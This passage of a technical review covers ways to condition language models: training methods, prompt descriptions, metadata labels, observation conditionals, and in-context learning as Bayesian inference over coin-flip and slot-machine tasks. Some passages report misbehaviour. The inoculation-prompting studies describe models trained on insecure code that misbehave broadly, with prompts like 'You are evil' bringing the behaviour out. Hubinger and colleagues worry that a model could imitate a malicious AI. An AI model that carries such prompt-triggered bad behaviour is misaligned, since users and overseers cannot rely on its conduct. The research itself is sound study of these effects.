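Ordinary reward training aims instead to make the average reward as high as possible. To show the difference, Hu and colleagues asked a version of GPT-J for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The KL divergence of its answers from a uniform distribution was 3.37 before training and about 0.0001 after training with a generative flow network. Ordinary reward training made most of the outputs valid but left them heavily skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward. The target in this experiment has only 101 outcomes and isn't the model's own conditional distribution, so the experiment shows the aim of flow network training better than it shows the method's accuracy on long texts.

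*GrammarRL* (2026) combines reward training with a mask. Training rewards each complete text the model generates under the mask and penalizes the model for moving too far from the original. This can steer the model away from beginnings that the mask permits but that lead to bad texts. But the rewards also change the relative probabilities of valid texts, so the output is not meant to match the original model's conditional distribution.

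### Training with later tokens in view

Training can also let a prompt include tokens that come later in the text. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program cuts a text into a beginning, a middle and an ending, and moves the middle after the ending. The model still learns to predict the rearranged text from left to right. A user can then supply the beginning and the ending as a prompt, and the model writes the middle as easily as it continues any other prompt. In *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*, Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) credit the method to Bavarian and colleagues (2022) and note that it doesn't cover other arrangements of known tokens.

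Lu and colleagues' own system, AC-GPT, accepts known tokens at any position. It places copies of them before the text, each with its original position number. To require "coat" as the second word of a toy text, for example, a program would supply a copy of "coat" labelled as position two, and the network's probabilities for the first word would then depend on it. During training, they choose random blocks of each text as the known tokens and calculate the log loss only on the remaining tokens. The network's design stays the same, so they can fine-tune an existing model.

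They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on Wikipedia articles and compared it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. The table gives the perplexity on the unknown tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, so lower is better. The ordinary model could use only earlier tokens.

| Known tokens | AC-GPT | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.81 | 6.64 |
| Random blocks throughout the text | 5.62 | 6.64 |
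| Beginning and ending | 6.26 | 6.36 |

Knowing later tokens helped a lot when they were scattered through the text, but much less for infilling. Lu and colleagues suggest that the infilling test differed too much from the random blocks used in training. Distance may also matter, since an ending can be hundreds of tokens from the start of a gap, whereas scattered blocks are often close to the words the model has to predict. The first row shows a small loss in accuracy on ordinary text.

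Fill-in-the-middle training and AC-GPT both learn from collected text, so they estimate the source's conditional distribution, not the original model's. Nothing forces a model's probabilities under different conditions to be consistent. For example, an AC-GPT version of the toy model could give "rain" a probability of 0.6 given that "coat" comes second, even though its own left-to-right probabilities imply 0.69.

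## Describing a property in a prompt, and what the words are evidence of

Someone who wants a valid chess game can just type "Below is a valid chess game", and a good model will usually produce one. A reader raised this objection under Jermyn's post, which lists a valid chess game among the conditions that no set of fixed tokens can express. Jermyn conceded that chess was not a great example and said that "never involves violence" was a better one. His claim was that prompting alone can't reach some conditionals that fine-tuning can. Filtering can reach any of them, but it may take too many attempts.

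The reader then brought up prompt tuning. A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. Prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of the text and adjusts them by training, while the network's weights stay the same. It had matched full fine-tuning on large models, so the reader suggested that prompts may only seem limited because people are bad at writing them. Jermyn replied that the tuned vectors don't correspond to any tokens, so they don't fix part of a text, and that the method is closer to fine-tuning. The reader answered that the vectors still enter the model the same way a prompt does, and asked why dropping the requirement that prompts make sense to people would create a new kind of conditional.

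Jermyn is right about the definition. A vector that matches no token has no probability in the joint distribution, so the distribution can't be conditioned on it. But the reader asked what prompts can achieve, which the definition doesn't settle. There are so many possible prompts that one may come close to doing what the tuned vectors do. Whether a plain description of the property is such a prompt depends on how those words occur in the model's distribution.

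### When a description is equivalent to the condition

Let c be a property, d the event that a text opens with a description of c, and x the text that follows. The distribution after the description is a mixture of texts that have the property and texts that don't:

p(x | d) = p(c | d) × p(x | d, c) + p(not c | d) × p(x | d, not c)

It equals p(x | c) for every x only if the description is both true and typical:

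- True: p(c | d) = 1, so every text introduced this way has the property.
- Typical: p(x | d, c) = p(x | c), so the introduced texts that have the property are distributed like all texts that have it.

The proof is short. Since p(x | c) is zero for any text without the property, p(x | d) must be zero there too, which makes the description true. The mixture then reduces to p(x | d, c), which must equal p(x | c).

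In a page of exercises, "Below is a valid chess game" might appear above a game with an illegal move for the reader to find. If a model's training data includes many such pages, the description isn't always true in that data. A beginners' book might use the same words to introduce the shortest possible checkmate, which comes on Black's second move. That description is true, but a model that had seen the phrase only in such books would write games far shorter than most valid ones.

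"Never involves violence" can fail in both ways. Here are 1,000 invented texts, a few of which open with a notice that they contain no violence:

| Kind of text | Total | Without violence | With the notice | With the notice and without violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, manuals and invoices | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Children's stories | 100 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Other stories and news | 300 | 110 | 0 | 0 |

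Conditioning on the absence of violence leaves 800 texts, of which 75 per cent are recipes, manuals and invoices and 11 per cent are children's stories. Conditioning on the notice leaves ten children's stories, one of them violent. Filtering would remove the violent one, but the rest would still all be children's stories. People mention the absence of violence where a reader might have expected some, so the notice is also evidence about the kind of text. (This may suit the user. Someone who asks for a story without violence doesn't want an invoice.)

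Fine-tuning can also stop a model from behaving as its prompt describes. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested prompts that described bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, and found that they often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings, which told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor, worked better.

### Labels added during training

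Developers who control the training data can make a description true and typical by construction. Suppose a program puts a label L in front of every training text that has property c, and no others. Conditioning on the prefix L is then the same as conditioning on the whole text having property c, so p(x | L) = p(x | c) in the labelled source.

In the toy example, this moves the winter classifier's label from the end of each text to the start. A model trained on the labelled texts learns to begin with "rain" 61 per cent of the time after "winter", without looking ahead. The classifier scores each training text once and isn't used during sampling.

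However, labels don't make hard conditions easy to satisfy. If a source writes "N, p, q", where p and q are primes and N is their product, then N is a label for the pair. A model prompted with N has to factor it to continue the text faithfully, and no fast model can do that if factoring is hard.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on text labelled in this way. They called the labels control codes and based most of them on where the text was published. Given the code for horror stories and the words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a handle being pulled through a hole. Given the code for product reviews, it wrote that a knife "is a tool and this one does the job well". Users could also add a star rating to the review code, or begin the prompt with an invented web address containing a topic and a date.

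Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels for judged properties. A classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and a program put a "good" or "bad" token before it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. The model learned from all the text, but the researchers then sampled from it only after "good". Its samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model trained on the same amount of unlabelled text. There was no reason to expect zero toxicity, since the threshold allowed some and the model only approximates the labelled source.

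Training can also use labels that already exist. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address before its text for the first 90 per cent of training. They left the addresses out for the rest so that the model would also work without them. They then wrote an address to suit each of ten tests, including one for an invented site called "factquizmaster". These addresses raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, and that of a model trained without addresses from 55.7 to 55.8. The half-point gain is small and comes from a single training run, but some addresses had larger effects on individual tests. Without worked examples in the prompt, the address of a real trivia site raised the score on a test of common-sense questions from 54.7 to 60.9, and the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts,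 lowered it to 53.6.

The invented address is a description written in a format that training had made informative. It isn't a label in the sense above, because no training text carried it. The model can only have generalised from its parts.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars and found that labels made them worse at inferring the kind of text from a short opening. A model that always has a label during training gets less practice at this inference.

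*Safety Pretraining* (2025) puts the label inside the text. A program inserts a warning token at scattered points in unsafe passages of the training data and nowhere else. If the trained model gives this token a high probability, the text so far resembles unsafe text, and the decoding program steers away from such text. The token's probability is a rough substitute for a look-ahead probability.

Inoculation prompting uses labels in training prompts to keep a trait out of a model's ordinary answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on examples of insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. When the training examples carried a system prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil, the wider bad behaviour rarely appeared without such a prompt. The prompt "You are evil" still brought it out, and "You write insecure code" and even "You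 write secure code" did so to some extent. The model had evidently tied the behaviour to a range of similar prompts as well as to the exact label.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives the inoculation prompt only to training examples that show the unwanted trait. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negations of the inoculation prompt. The paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that trigger the trait. A second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts that elicit the trait strongly before training work better as inoculation prompts.

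### Observation conditionals

In all these examples, a program could check the property by reading the text. Users often want to condition on something outside the text, such as a medical claim being correct or an author being an expert. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explain why this is difficult by comparing a language model's training data to the output of a camera.

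The comparison with a camera comes from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and others, in which a system predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond. Asking the system what happens if the camera shows a diamond is therefore different from asking what happens if the diamond is there. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events in the world into training text. People write about some of those events, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and split it into tokens.

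Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what the camera records an observation conditional. If o is the words in the prompt and w a possible state of the world, an ideal predictor continues the text with

p(x | o) = sum over all w of p(w | o) × p(x | w, o)

The prompt affects the first factor through Bayes' rule, by giving more weight to states of the world in which someone would have written o. These may include states in which o is false. The result also depends on the information the model already has. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt states that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

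Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend). The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, which is probably what an article with that title would have said. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The added words made such a claim more probable, but the claim may be false, and they say they can't tell whether this was the model's best attempt. The model was also fine-tuned, so it may not have been predicting articles at all.

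### A proof from the future

Suppose a user writes a prompt with the name of a leading mathematics journal, the date March 2041 and the title "A proof of Goldbach's conjecture". Suppose also that nobody had proved the conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, when the model's training data were collected. The user hopes to condition on the text containing a correct proof, but an ideal predictor conditions on someone having written this heading, which a person might do for several reasons.

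The second column of this table gives invented probabilities for four of them. One per cent is a high estimate for a genuine paper, because it assumes that the model allows for documents written after its training data were collected. The other columns show what happens if the user adds two newspaper reports saying that experts have confirmed the proof.

| Origin of the heading | Probability given the heading | Probability that such reports accompany it | Probability given both |
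|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine paper from 2041 | 1% | 0.2 | 2.8% |
| Fiction or parody | 60% | 0.1 | 84.2% |
| A mistaken proof | 30% | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| A prompt for a language model | 9% | 0.1 | 12.6% |

The newspaper reports almost rule out a mistaken proof, because newspapers seldom confirm mistaken proofs. They do little to rule out fiction, since a novelist who invents a proof can also invent the reports. Even if the predictor treated the text as a genuine paper, it would still have to write the proof, which may be as hard to find as the factors of a long number.

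Hubinger and colleagues reply that the user can add better evidence. The user could condition on seeing the text on several days, none of them April Fools' Day, along with technical analyses from other sources and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. They think this would probably be enough to rule out fiction. But anyone can check a digital signature, and only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one, so a user can't supply one from a researcher who has never seen the proof. A model able to check signatures would treat a false one as strong evidence that it was reading a prompt.

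Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training the model with each text's true address and date. In the example, suppose a genuine paper carries the journal's address with probability 0.5, a mistaken proof with probability 0.001, and fiction or a prompt with probability 0.0001. Adding the address to the original heading then raises the probability of a genuine paper from 1 to 93 per cent. This works only while false labels are rare. If prompts with made-up addresses often get into the training data, raising a prompt's probability of carrying the address to 0.1, the probability of a genuine paper falls to 35 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend never training on false labels. They also point out that an address is still only an observation, which someone could have faked. For a date in 2041, there is also no training text from which the model could learn what follows it.

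Perhaps the model could recognise that a text is a prompt and still continue it as if the events it describes had happened. Hubinger and colleagues prefer this to hiding from the model that the text is a prompt, because a capable model could detect many fake details that a user couldn't avoid including. They think training could plausibly produce this behaviour, but are quite uncertain.

Hubinger and colleagues have little evidence about real models. A version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It sometimes accepted an article dated 2100 after rejecting the same article dated 2050, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They had earlier included an example in which a future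 date improved an answer, but removed it after further tests left them unconvinced that the effect was real.

An impressive text can also be evidence of an author the user didn't intend. They write that an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by two people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. A prompt that implies superhuman research may likewise lead the model to imitate an AI system, and they worry that the system it imitates might be malicious.

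### The model's own words as evidence

A language model conditions on the tokens it has already written just as it does on the prompt. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' samples, GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author straight after the title, it wrote "Sophia". The bland essay may have served as evidence of an AI author, although fine-tuning or the position of the byline could also explain the difference.

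This is correct for sampling a text, but it is a problem when the text is supposed to match a fact that the people in the training data could see and the model has no access to.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in each box half the time, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. If the model then chooses a box itself, it picks each box with probability one half. After choosing, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in the records contained the prize. The correct probability is one half, because the model's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is.

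Ortega and colleagues say that the model should treat its own choice as an intervention, written do(a), and the contents of the box as an ordinary observation. With θ for the location of the prize, a for the box chosen and o for what is inside, the two calculations are:

p(o | a) = sum over θ of p(o | θ, a) × p(θ | a)

p(o | do(a)) = sum over θ of p(o | θ, a) × p(θ)

Conditioning revises the probability of θ based on the choice, which is right if the expert made the choice, while intervening leaves it unchanged. The probability that the prize is in the opened box is 1 under conditioning and 1/2 under intervening.

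The same thing happens with the toy packing lists if people know the weather but write down only the item. If a person wrote "coat", the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.69, as before. If the model wrote it without knowing the weather, the probability stays at 0.2. Suppose the user then adds a forecast of sun from a service that is right 80 per cent of the time. Conditioning on both the word and the forecast gives sun a probability of 0.08 × 0.8 / (0.08 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2) = 0.64. Treating "coat" as an intervention removes the probabilities of writing it in each kind of weather (0.1 for sun and 0.9 for rain), so the probability of sun becomes 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

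The error can sustain itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert being imitated chose the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. A model that conditions on its own choices treats each one as evidence that the chosen machine is the best, raising its odds against any other machine by a factor of 6. A loss lowers those odds by a factor of only 3, so choosing a machine and losing still doubles them. In two of three 20-round runs, the model that conditioned on its choices ended up mostly repeating a bad machine, whereas treating choices as interventions moved all three runs towards the best one.

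Conditioning and intervening give nearly the same answer when the other text already reveals the hidden fact. If the user has said that the trip will be rainy, the word "coat" in the model's own output adds no information about the weather. The difference is large only when the prompt gives so little information that the model has to guess.

In principle, a model could learn to treat its own tokens differently from other text, using the role markers in a chat to identify them. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model makes its own choice and an expert then shows what the right choice would have been. This method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact, and a fixed collection of text doesn't include one.

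Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, study further training on the results of the model's own actions, a remedy that needs no expert. If the model opens boxes at random and is trained on the results, half of the new records show a frog, and its predicted probability of a frog after opening a box moves towards one half. They suggest that fine-tuning chatbots on their own outputs may work partly for this reason, though their experiments used small models playing simple games. Their example of the problem is a model that can't identify the author of a research paper, outputs "Maxwell", and then continues as if that name were established.

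Douglas and colleagues also show that a model conditioned on success can choose badly because its first choice doesn't account for how it will play later. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Only a third of winning random players started with diamonds, so a model trained on random play and given a label for winning starts with diamonds a third of the time. It would do better to start with diamonds every time, because the label would then make it choose diamonds twice more and win. Retraining the model on its own play and conditioning on winning again raises the share of games that start with diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

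### Tests with altered histories

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. The researchers gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. At every turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

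Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in models with over 200 billion weights. Such models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history but got worse when the history contained errors. A model would behave this way if it took the earlier answers as evidence of a writer who makes mistakes. The experiment didn't compare the model's own errors with the same errors attributed to someone else, so it doesn't show that the model fails to recognise its own words.

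The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the prefix may have let them treat each turn separately. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models that didn't reason. The difficulty of each step seems to matter too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count over many turns when they only had to add one each time.

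Words in a reasoning model's current reasoning can still sway it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted models at 240 points while they were deciding on a move in a grid, and added one sentence to their reasoning. One version said that another look at the grid had shown a different move to be correct. This shifted the models' next action towards that move. A neutral sentence of similar form had much less effect, so the shift came mainly from what the sentence said. The shift was smaller later in the reasoning. The sentence counted as evidence even though nobody had looked at the grid again. Relying on such a sentence is usually sensible, because a model's reasoning normally depends on the grid, which is in the prompt.

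## Prompting as inference about which task is under way

Suppose a prompt lists three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word. A good model will usually continue with the French for the fourth word, even though the prompt never mentions translation. The model's weights don't change, so the examples can affect the output only as part of the prefix. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie and colleagues proposed the inference claim, which is that a language model does this by inferring which latent task the text comes from.

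### The Bayes predictor

Let τ be a latent task, and let P(τ) be the share of source texts that come from it. After a prompt s, the source's conditional distribution over continuations x is

p(x | s) = sum over all τ of P(τ | s) × p(x | τ, s)

By Bayes' rule, P(τ | s) is proportional to P(τ) × p(s | τ), so a task gains weight if it makes the prompt probable. A predictor that outputs these averages is the Bayes predictor for the source. (Observation conditionals have the same form, with states of the world in place of tasks.)

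Log loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the source's probabilities, so if every source text comes from a latent task, training pushes the model towards this predictor. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to 2019 work by Ortega and colleagues. The argument assumes that the network can represent the averages and that training continues until it learns them. In practice, limited data and prompts unlike the training texts can also make a model deviate from the ideal predictor.

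The formula predicts very little until someone specifies the tasks and their probabilities, because any source fits it if each text counts as its own task. Even then, correct outputs don't show that the model represents tasks internally, as with the lookup table for packing lists.

Researchers therefore run many tests on artificial sources with known tasks. They often also assume that, given the task, the prompt carries no further information about the continuation, so that p(x | τ, s) = p(x | τ), as is true of coin flips.

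### Prompting towards a 70 per cent coin

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) considers a predictor trained on sequences of coin flips. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The user wants the predictor to behave like the 70 per cent coin, but the prompt can contain only flips.

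Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 per cent coin over the 20 per cent coin by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. After h heads and t tails the odds are 3.5ʰ × 0.375ᵗ. Ten heads therefore favour the 70 per cent coin more strongly than seven heads and three tails do, although the mixed sequence looks more like the task.

| Prompt | Odds for the 70 per cent coin | Probability of heads on the next flip |
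|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.45 |
| Seven heads, three tails | About 340 to 1 | 0.6985 |
| Ten heads | About 276,000 to 1 | 0.699998 |

The best ten-flip prompt for getting the predictor to imitate the 70 per cent coin is all heads, although that coin produces ten heads in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. After this prompt, the predictor gives heads a probability of no more than 70 per cent, because no coin in its training data favours heads more strongly. If the ten flips are instead sampled from the 70 per cent coin, about one prompt in 21 has four heads or fewer and so favours the wrong coin.

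The effect of a prompt depends on the training data. If the training coins' biases were spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the Bayes predictor would give heads a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Ten heads would raise it to 0.92, far above the target, and seven heads and three tails would give 0.67. The user therefore needs to know the training distribution to choose a good prompt, but users of language models usually don't know it.

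The best prompt looks even less like the task when the two-coin predictor has to imitate a 60 per cent coin, which was not in its training data. For a single flip, the best prompt of up to ten flips is five heads and five tails, which gives heads a probability of 0.598. For long continuations, the best prompt is again all heads, because the 70 per cent coin is the closer of the two to the target. For continuations of intermediate length, Wenliang and colleagues found that the best prompt length followed no obvious pattern and could jump when they raised the maximum length. They suggest that earlier studies may have found short prompts best partly because they searched too few long ones.

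### How reliably a search finds the best prompt

In these experiments, Wenliang and colleagues scored a prompt by the average log loss on continuations of 1 to 100 flips from the target coin. They tried every prompt of up to 5, 10 or 15 flips, which is 65,534 prompts when the limit is 15. They calculated the best prompt for the Bayes predictor exactly, then repeated the search using samples of 10 to 10,000 continuations, as someone without access to the full distribution would have to. They also searched for prompts for six kinds of neural network, training 30 copies of each.

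With the 70 per cent target and prompts of at most five flips, the sampled searches mostly found the best prompt if the continuations were long. With prompts of up to ten flips, searches on the transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, mostly missed it even with many long continuations. More data didn't always help. For the Bayes predictor with single-flip continuations, a prompt that leaves some doubt about the coin can fit the sample better than an all-heads prompt if fewer than 70 per cent of the sampled flips are heads. The chance of getting at least 70 per cent heads falls from 65 per cent in a sample of ten flips to 55 per cent in a sample of 100.

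Many prompts are also almost equally good. If the Bayes predictor assigns probability w to the right coin after a prompt, its average extra loss over the whole continuation is at most −log w, whatever the continuation's length. For a prompt of seven heads and three tails, this bound is about 0.003. The obvious prompt is therefore good enough in practice, and the search's unreliability matters mainly to someone who wants to learn something from the winning prompt. The searches did better with training coins of every bias, where a wrong prompt increases the loss more.

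Demonstrations can be poor prompts too. In another experiment, each training sequence showed an agent making eight choices between two slot machines, then 300 between two new machines. The agents ranged from random players to experts. The first eight choices gave information about the agent's skill but not about which new machine was better. Wenliang and colleagues again tried every possible prompt, this time looking for the highest winnings. The best prompts showed an agent that explored little and kept choosing the machine that paid. Prompts taken from real records of the expert led to lower winnings, possibly because an expert that is still exploring looks much like a random player. These records had to be four times as long as the best prompt to produce the same winnings.

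Wenliang and colleagues also ran a test on language models, with film reviews as the texts and positive or negative sentiment as the task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on reviews, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidate prompts, and measured how well each prompt predicted real reviews of either kind. The best prompt was usually very short, and its sentiment didn't always match that of the reviews. The search rarely identified the best candidate with 250 reviews, and it needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time.

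These results resemble those for coins, but they don't show that the models infer sentiment in the same way, because nobody knows the Bayes predictor for film reviews. The independence assumption also fails here. As Wenliang and colleagues point out, a prompt that mentions the quality of the animation fits badly with a review of a live-action film, even if both are positive. This could be one reason short prompts did well.

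### Targets that prompts cannot reach

After three tails, the predictor trained on coins of every bias gives heads a probability of (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.2. This is exactly right for the next flip if the target is a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. But later flips still change the prediction. If the next flip is heads, the probability rises to 1/3, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 1/6. The target coin lands heads twice in a row 4 per cent of the time, while the predictor gives two heads a probability of 0.2 × 1/3, or about 6.7 per cent.

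A longer prompt solves the problem. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the predicted probability of heads is 0.2006, and one more head raises it by less than 0.001. Genewein and colleagues sketch a proof that, for any single target task with positive probability in training, some sufficiently long prompt makes the Bayes predictor match the task as closely as desired.

Prompting often doesn't work when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose the target source picks a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, with equal probability, and uses it for the whole sequence. An ideal predictor for this source gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip and 0.80 after five heads. To imitate it, a predictor trained on all biases would need to put its weight on two separate biases, 0.2 and 0.8. But after h heads and t tails, its weight on a bias b is proportional to bʰ × (1 −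 b)ᵗ, which never has more than one peak. A prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails gives the right probability for the first flip but concentrates the weight around fair coins, so five more heads raise the probability of heads only to 0.52.

Typical prompts narrow the range of plausible tasks, but some leave it unchanged, and an atypical one can widen it. If training covered only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave their probabilities unchanged. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of the training coins are fair and 1 per cent never land heads. Seven tails in a row then raise the probability of the rare kind from 1 to 56 per cent, so the predictor is much less certain which kind of coin it has than it was without a prompt. With more tails, it becomes increasingly certain that the coin is the rare kind.

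Genewein and colleagues also expect prompting to fail when the target task requires behaviour unlike that of any training task. For example, the two-coin predictor can match the 60 per cent coin for one flip but not indefinitely. They acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new for large language models, because nobody knows exactly what tasks the training data contain and the models can carry out complicated procedures described in the prompt.

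That last ability could also get around the limit on mixtures. Genewein and colleagues construct a source in which the beginning of each sequence is a program that defines the mixture for the rest. A Bayes predictor for that source can produce any mixture in its class when prompted with the right program. They call the construction artificial, but a written instruction to pick one of two coins and keep flipping it might work in a similar way if the training data include such instructions. They also consider a theoretical predictor that averages over all computable sources. For any computable distribution, there is a prompt that makes this predictor approximate it. The prompt may have to be very long, and whether a short one would be enough is an open problem.

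### Soft prompts

Soft prompts, the trained vectors used in prompt tuning, aren't tokens. The Bayesian argument therefore doesn't cover them, and their effect has to be measured.

Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias. One network was a transformer and the other an LSTM, an older type that processes text one token at a time. They then compared several ways of adapting the networks to a new target. When the target was a coin with a 20 per cent bias, even the best of the 64 possible six-flip prompts fell short of optimal prediction. A soft prompt of six vectors achieved optimal prediction in both networks, although training had never included such vectors. Its predictions stayed nearly optimal up to 200 flips, although the tuning had used only 50.

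No prompt produced optimal predictions for the mixture of a 20 and an 80 per cent coin. Soft prompts improved the predictions but fell short of optimal, even with 25 vectors. Training all the network's weights did reach the optimum, and so did LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the transformer's weights. The limit on mixtures therefore held for soft prompts in this experiment, even though the proof doesn't apply to them.

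Soft prompts also worked on a transformer with random, untrained weights. Six vectors made it predict flips from coins of every bias almost optimally, though its accuracy fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. An untrained network has no training tasks to choose between, so the vectors must have affected the transformer's computation in some other way. A successful soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the task in training.

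### Which next-token distributions prompts can produce

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) studied which probability distributions over the next token a prompt can produce in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B. They generated random target distributions with a chosen entropy, which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally probable. They then tuned prefixes of five tokens or five vectors to bring the model's output close to each target, and recorded the lowest KL divergence reached from several starting points.

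Targets with very low or very high entropy were easier to approximate than those with moderate entropy. At moderate entropy, a target was easier if one or a few tokens had much higher probabilities than the rest. Soft prompts generally came closer than real tokens, but they also failed on some targets.

Wang and colleagues found it easier to prompt a language model to produce its own distributions than random ones with the same entropy. They had made these targets by giving the model random tokens, so an exact prompt existed. But distributions from other models were also easier than random ones, and so were versions with the probabilities shuffled among the tokens. The shape of the distribution seems to matter as well as which tokens are probable.

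The overall pattern also appeared in models with random weights, so the inference claim doesn't explain it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the transformer's design or the softmax step causes it. A model computes each token's score by multiplying an internal vector with that token's vector, and the internal vector normally has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. This restricts the possible outputs whatever the prompt is. A high divergence also doesn't prove that no prompt would work, because the tuning method follows gradients and can get stuck.

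### Which tasks a trained model averages over

The two coin predictors used so far could both result from the same training data. Suppose someone picks two coins at random from coins of every possible bias, gets one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and one that does so 70 per cent of the time, and trains a model on flips of those two. If the model averages over the two coins in its data, it gives heads a probability of 0.70 after ten heads. If it averages over all the coins that could have been picked, it gives 0.92. Both are Bayes predictors, but they average over different lists of tasks.

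Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorising and generalising predictors. They trained small transformers on three kinds of problem: estimating what an urn contains from the balls drawn so far, fitting a line to noisy points, and labelling items from labelled examples. For each, they varied the number of training tasks and the amount of training. Models behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. Models trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalised at first, then shifted to memorising as training continued.

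Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training tasks, but it has to store all of them. In their account, a model's prediction is a weighted average of the two, with weight σ on memorising and 1 − σ on generalising. The log odds of memorising are

log( σ / (1 − σ) ) = γ × N¹⁻ᵅ × ΔL − log 2 × (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ)

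N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, measured by the size of their compressed code and data. The first term grows with training, so the model eventually switches to memorising, but training on more tasks raises K_M and delays the switch.

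Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers (α, β and γ) for each setting, and the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, even under training conditions they hadn't used for fitting. For the urns, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. This close fit is strong evidence that these small models behave like Bayes predictors. But the researchers chose problems for which two predictors would explain most of the behaviour, and they tested the models on sequences from the training tasks. A language model could be averaging over many more lists of tasks.

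Researchers disagree about whether generalising should count as Bayesian, since memorising is the optimal strategy for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that researchers should ask which assumptions would make generalising Bayesian. This is reasonable, but it makes the inference claim harder to refute, because if a model's behaviour doesn't match Bayesian inference over one list of tasks, defenders of the claim can always say the list was wrong.

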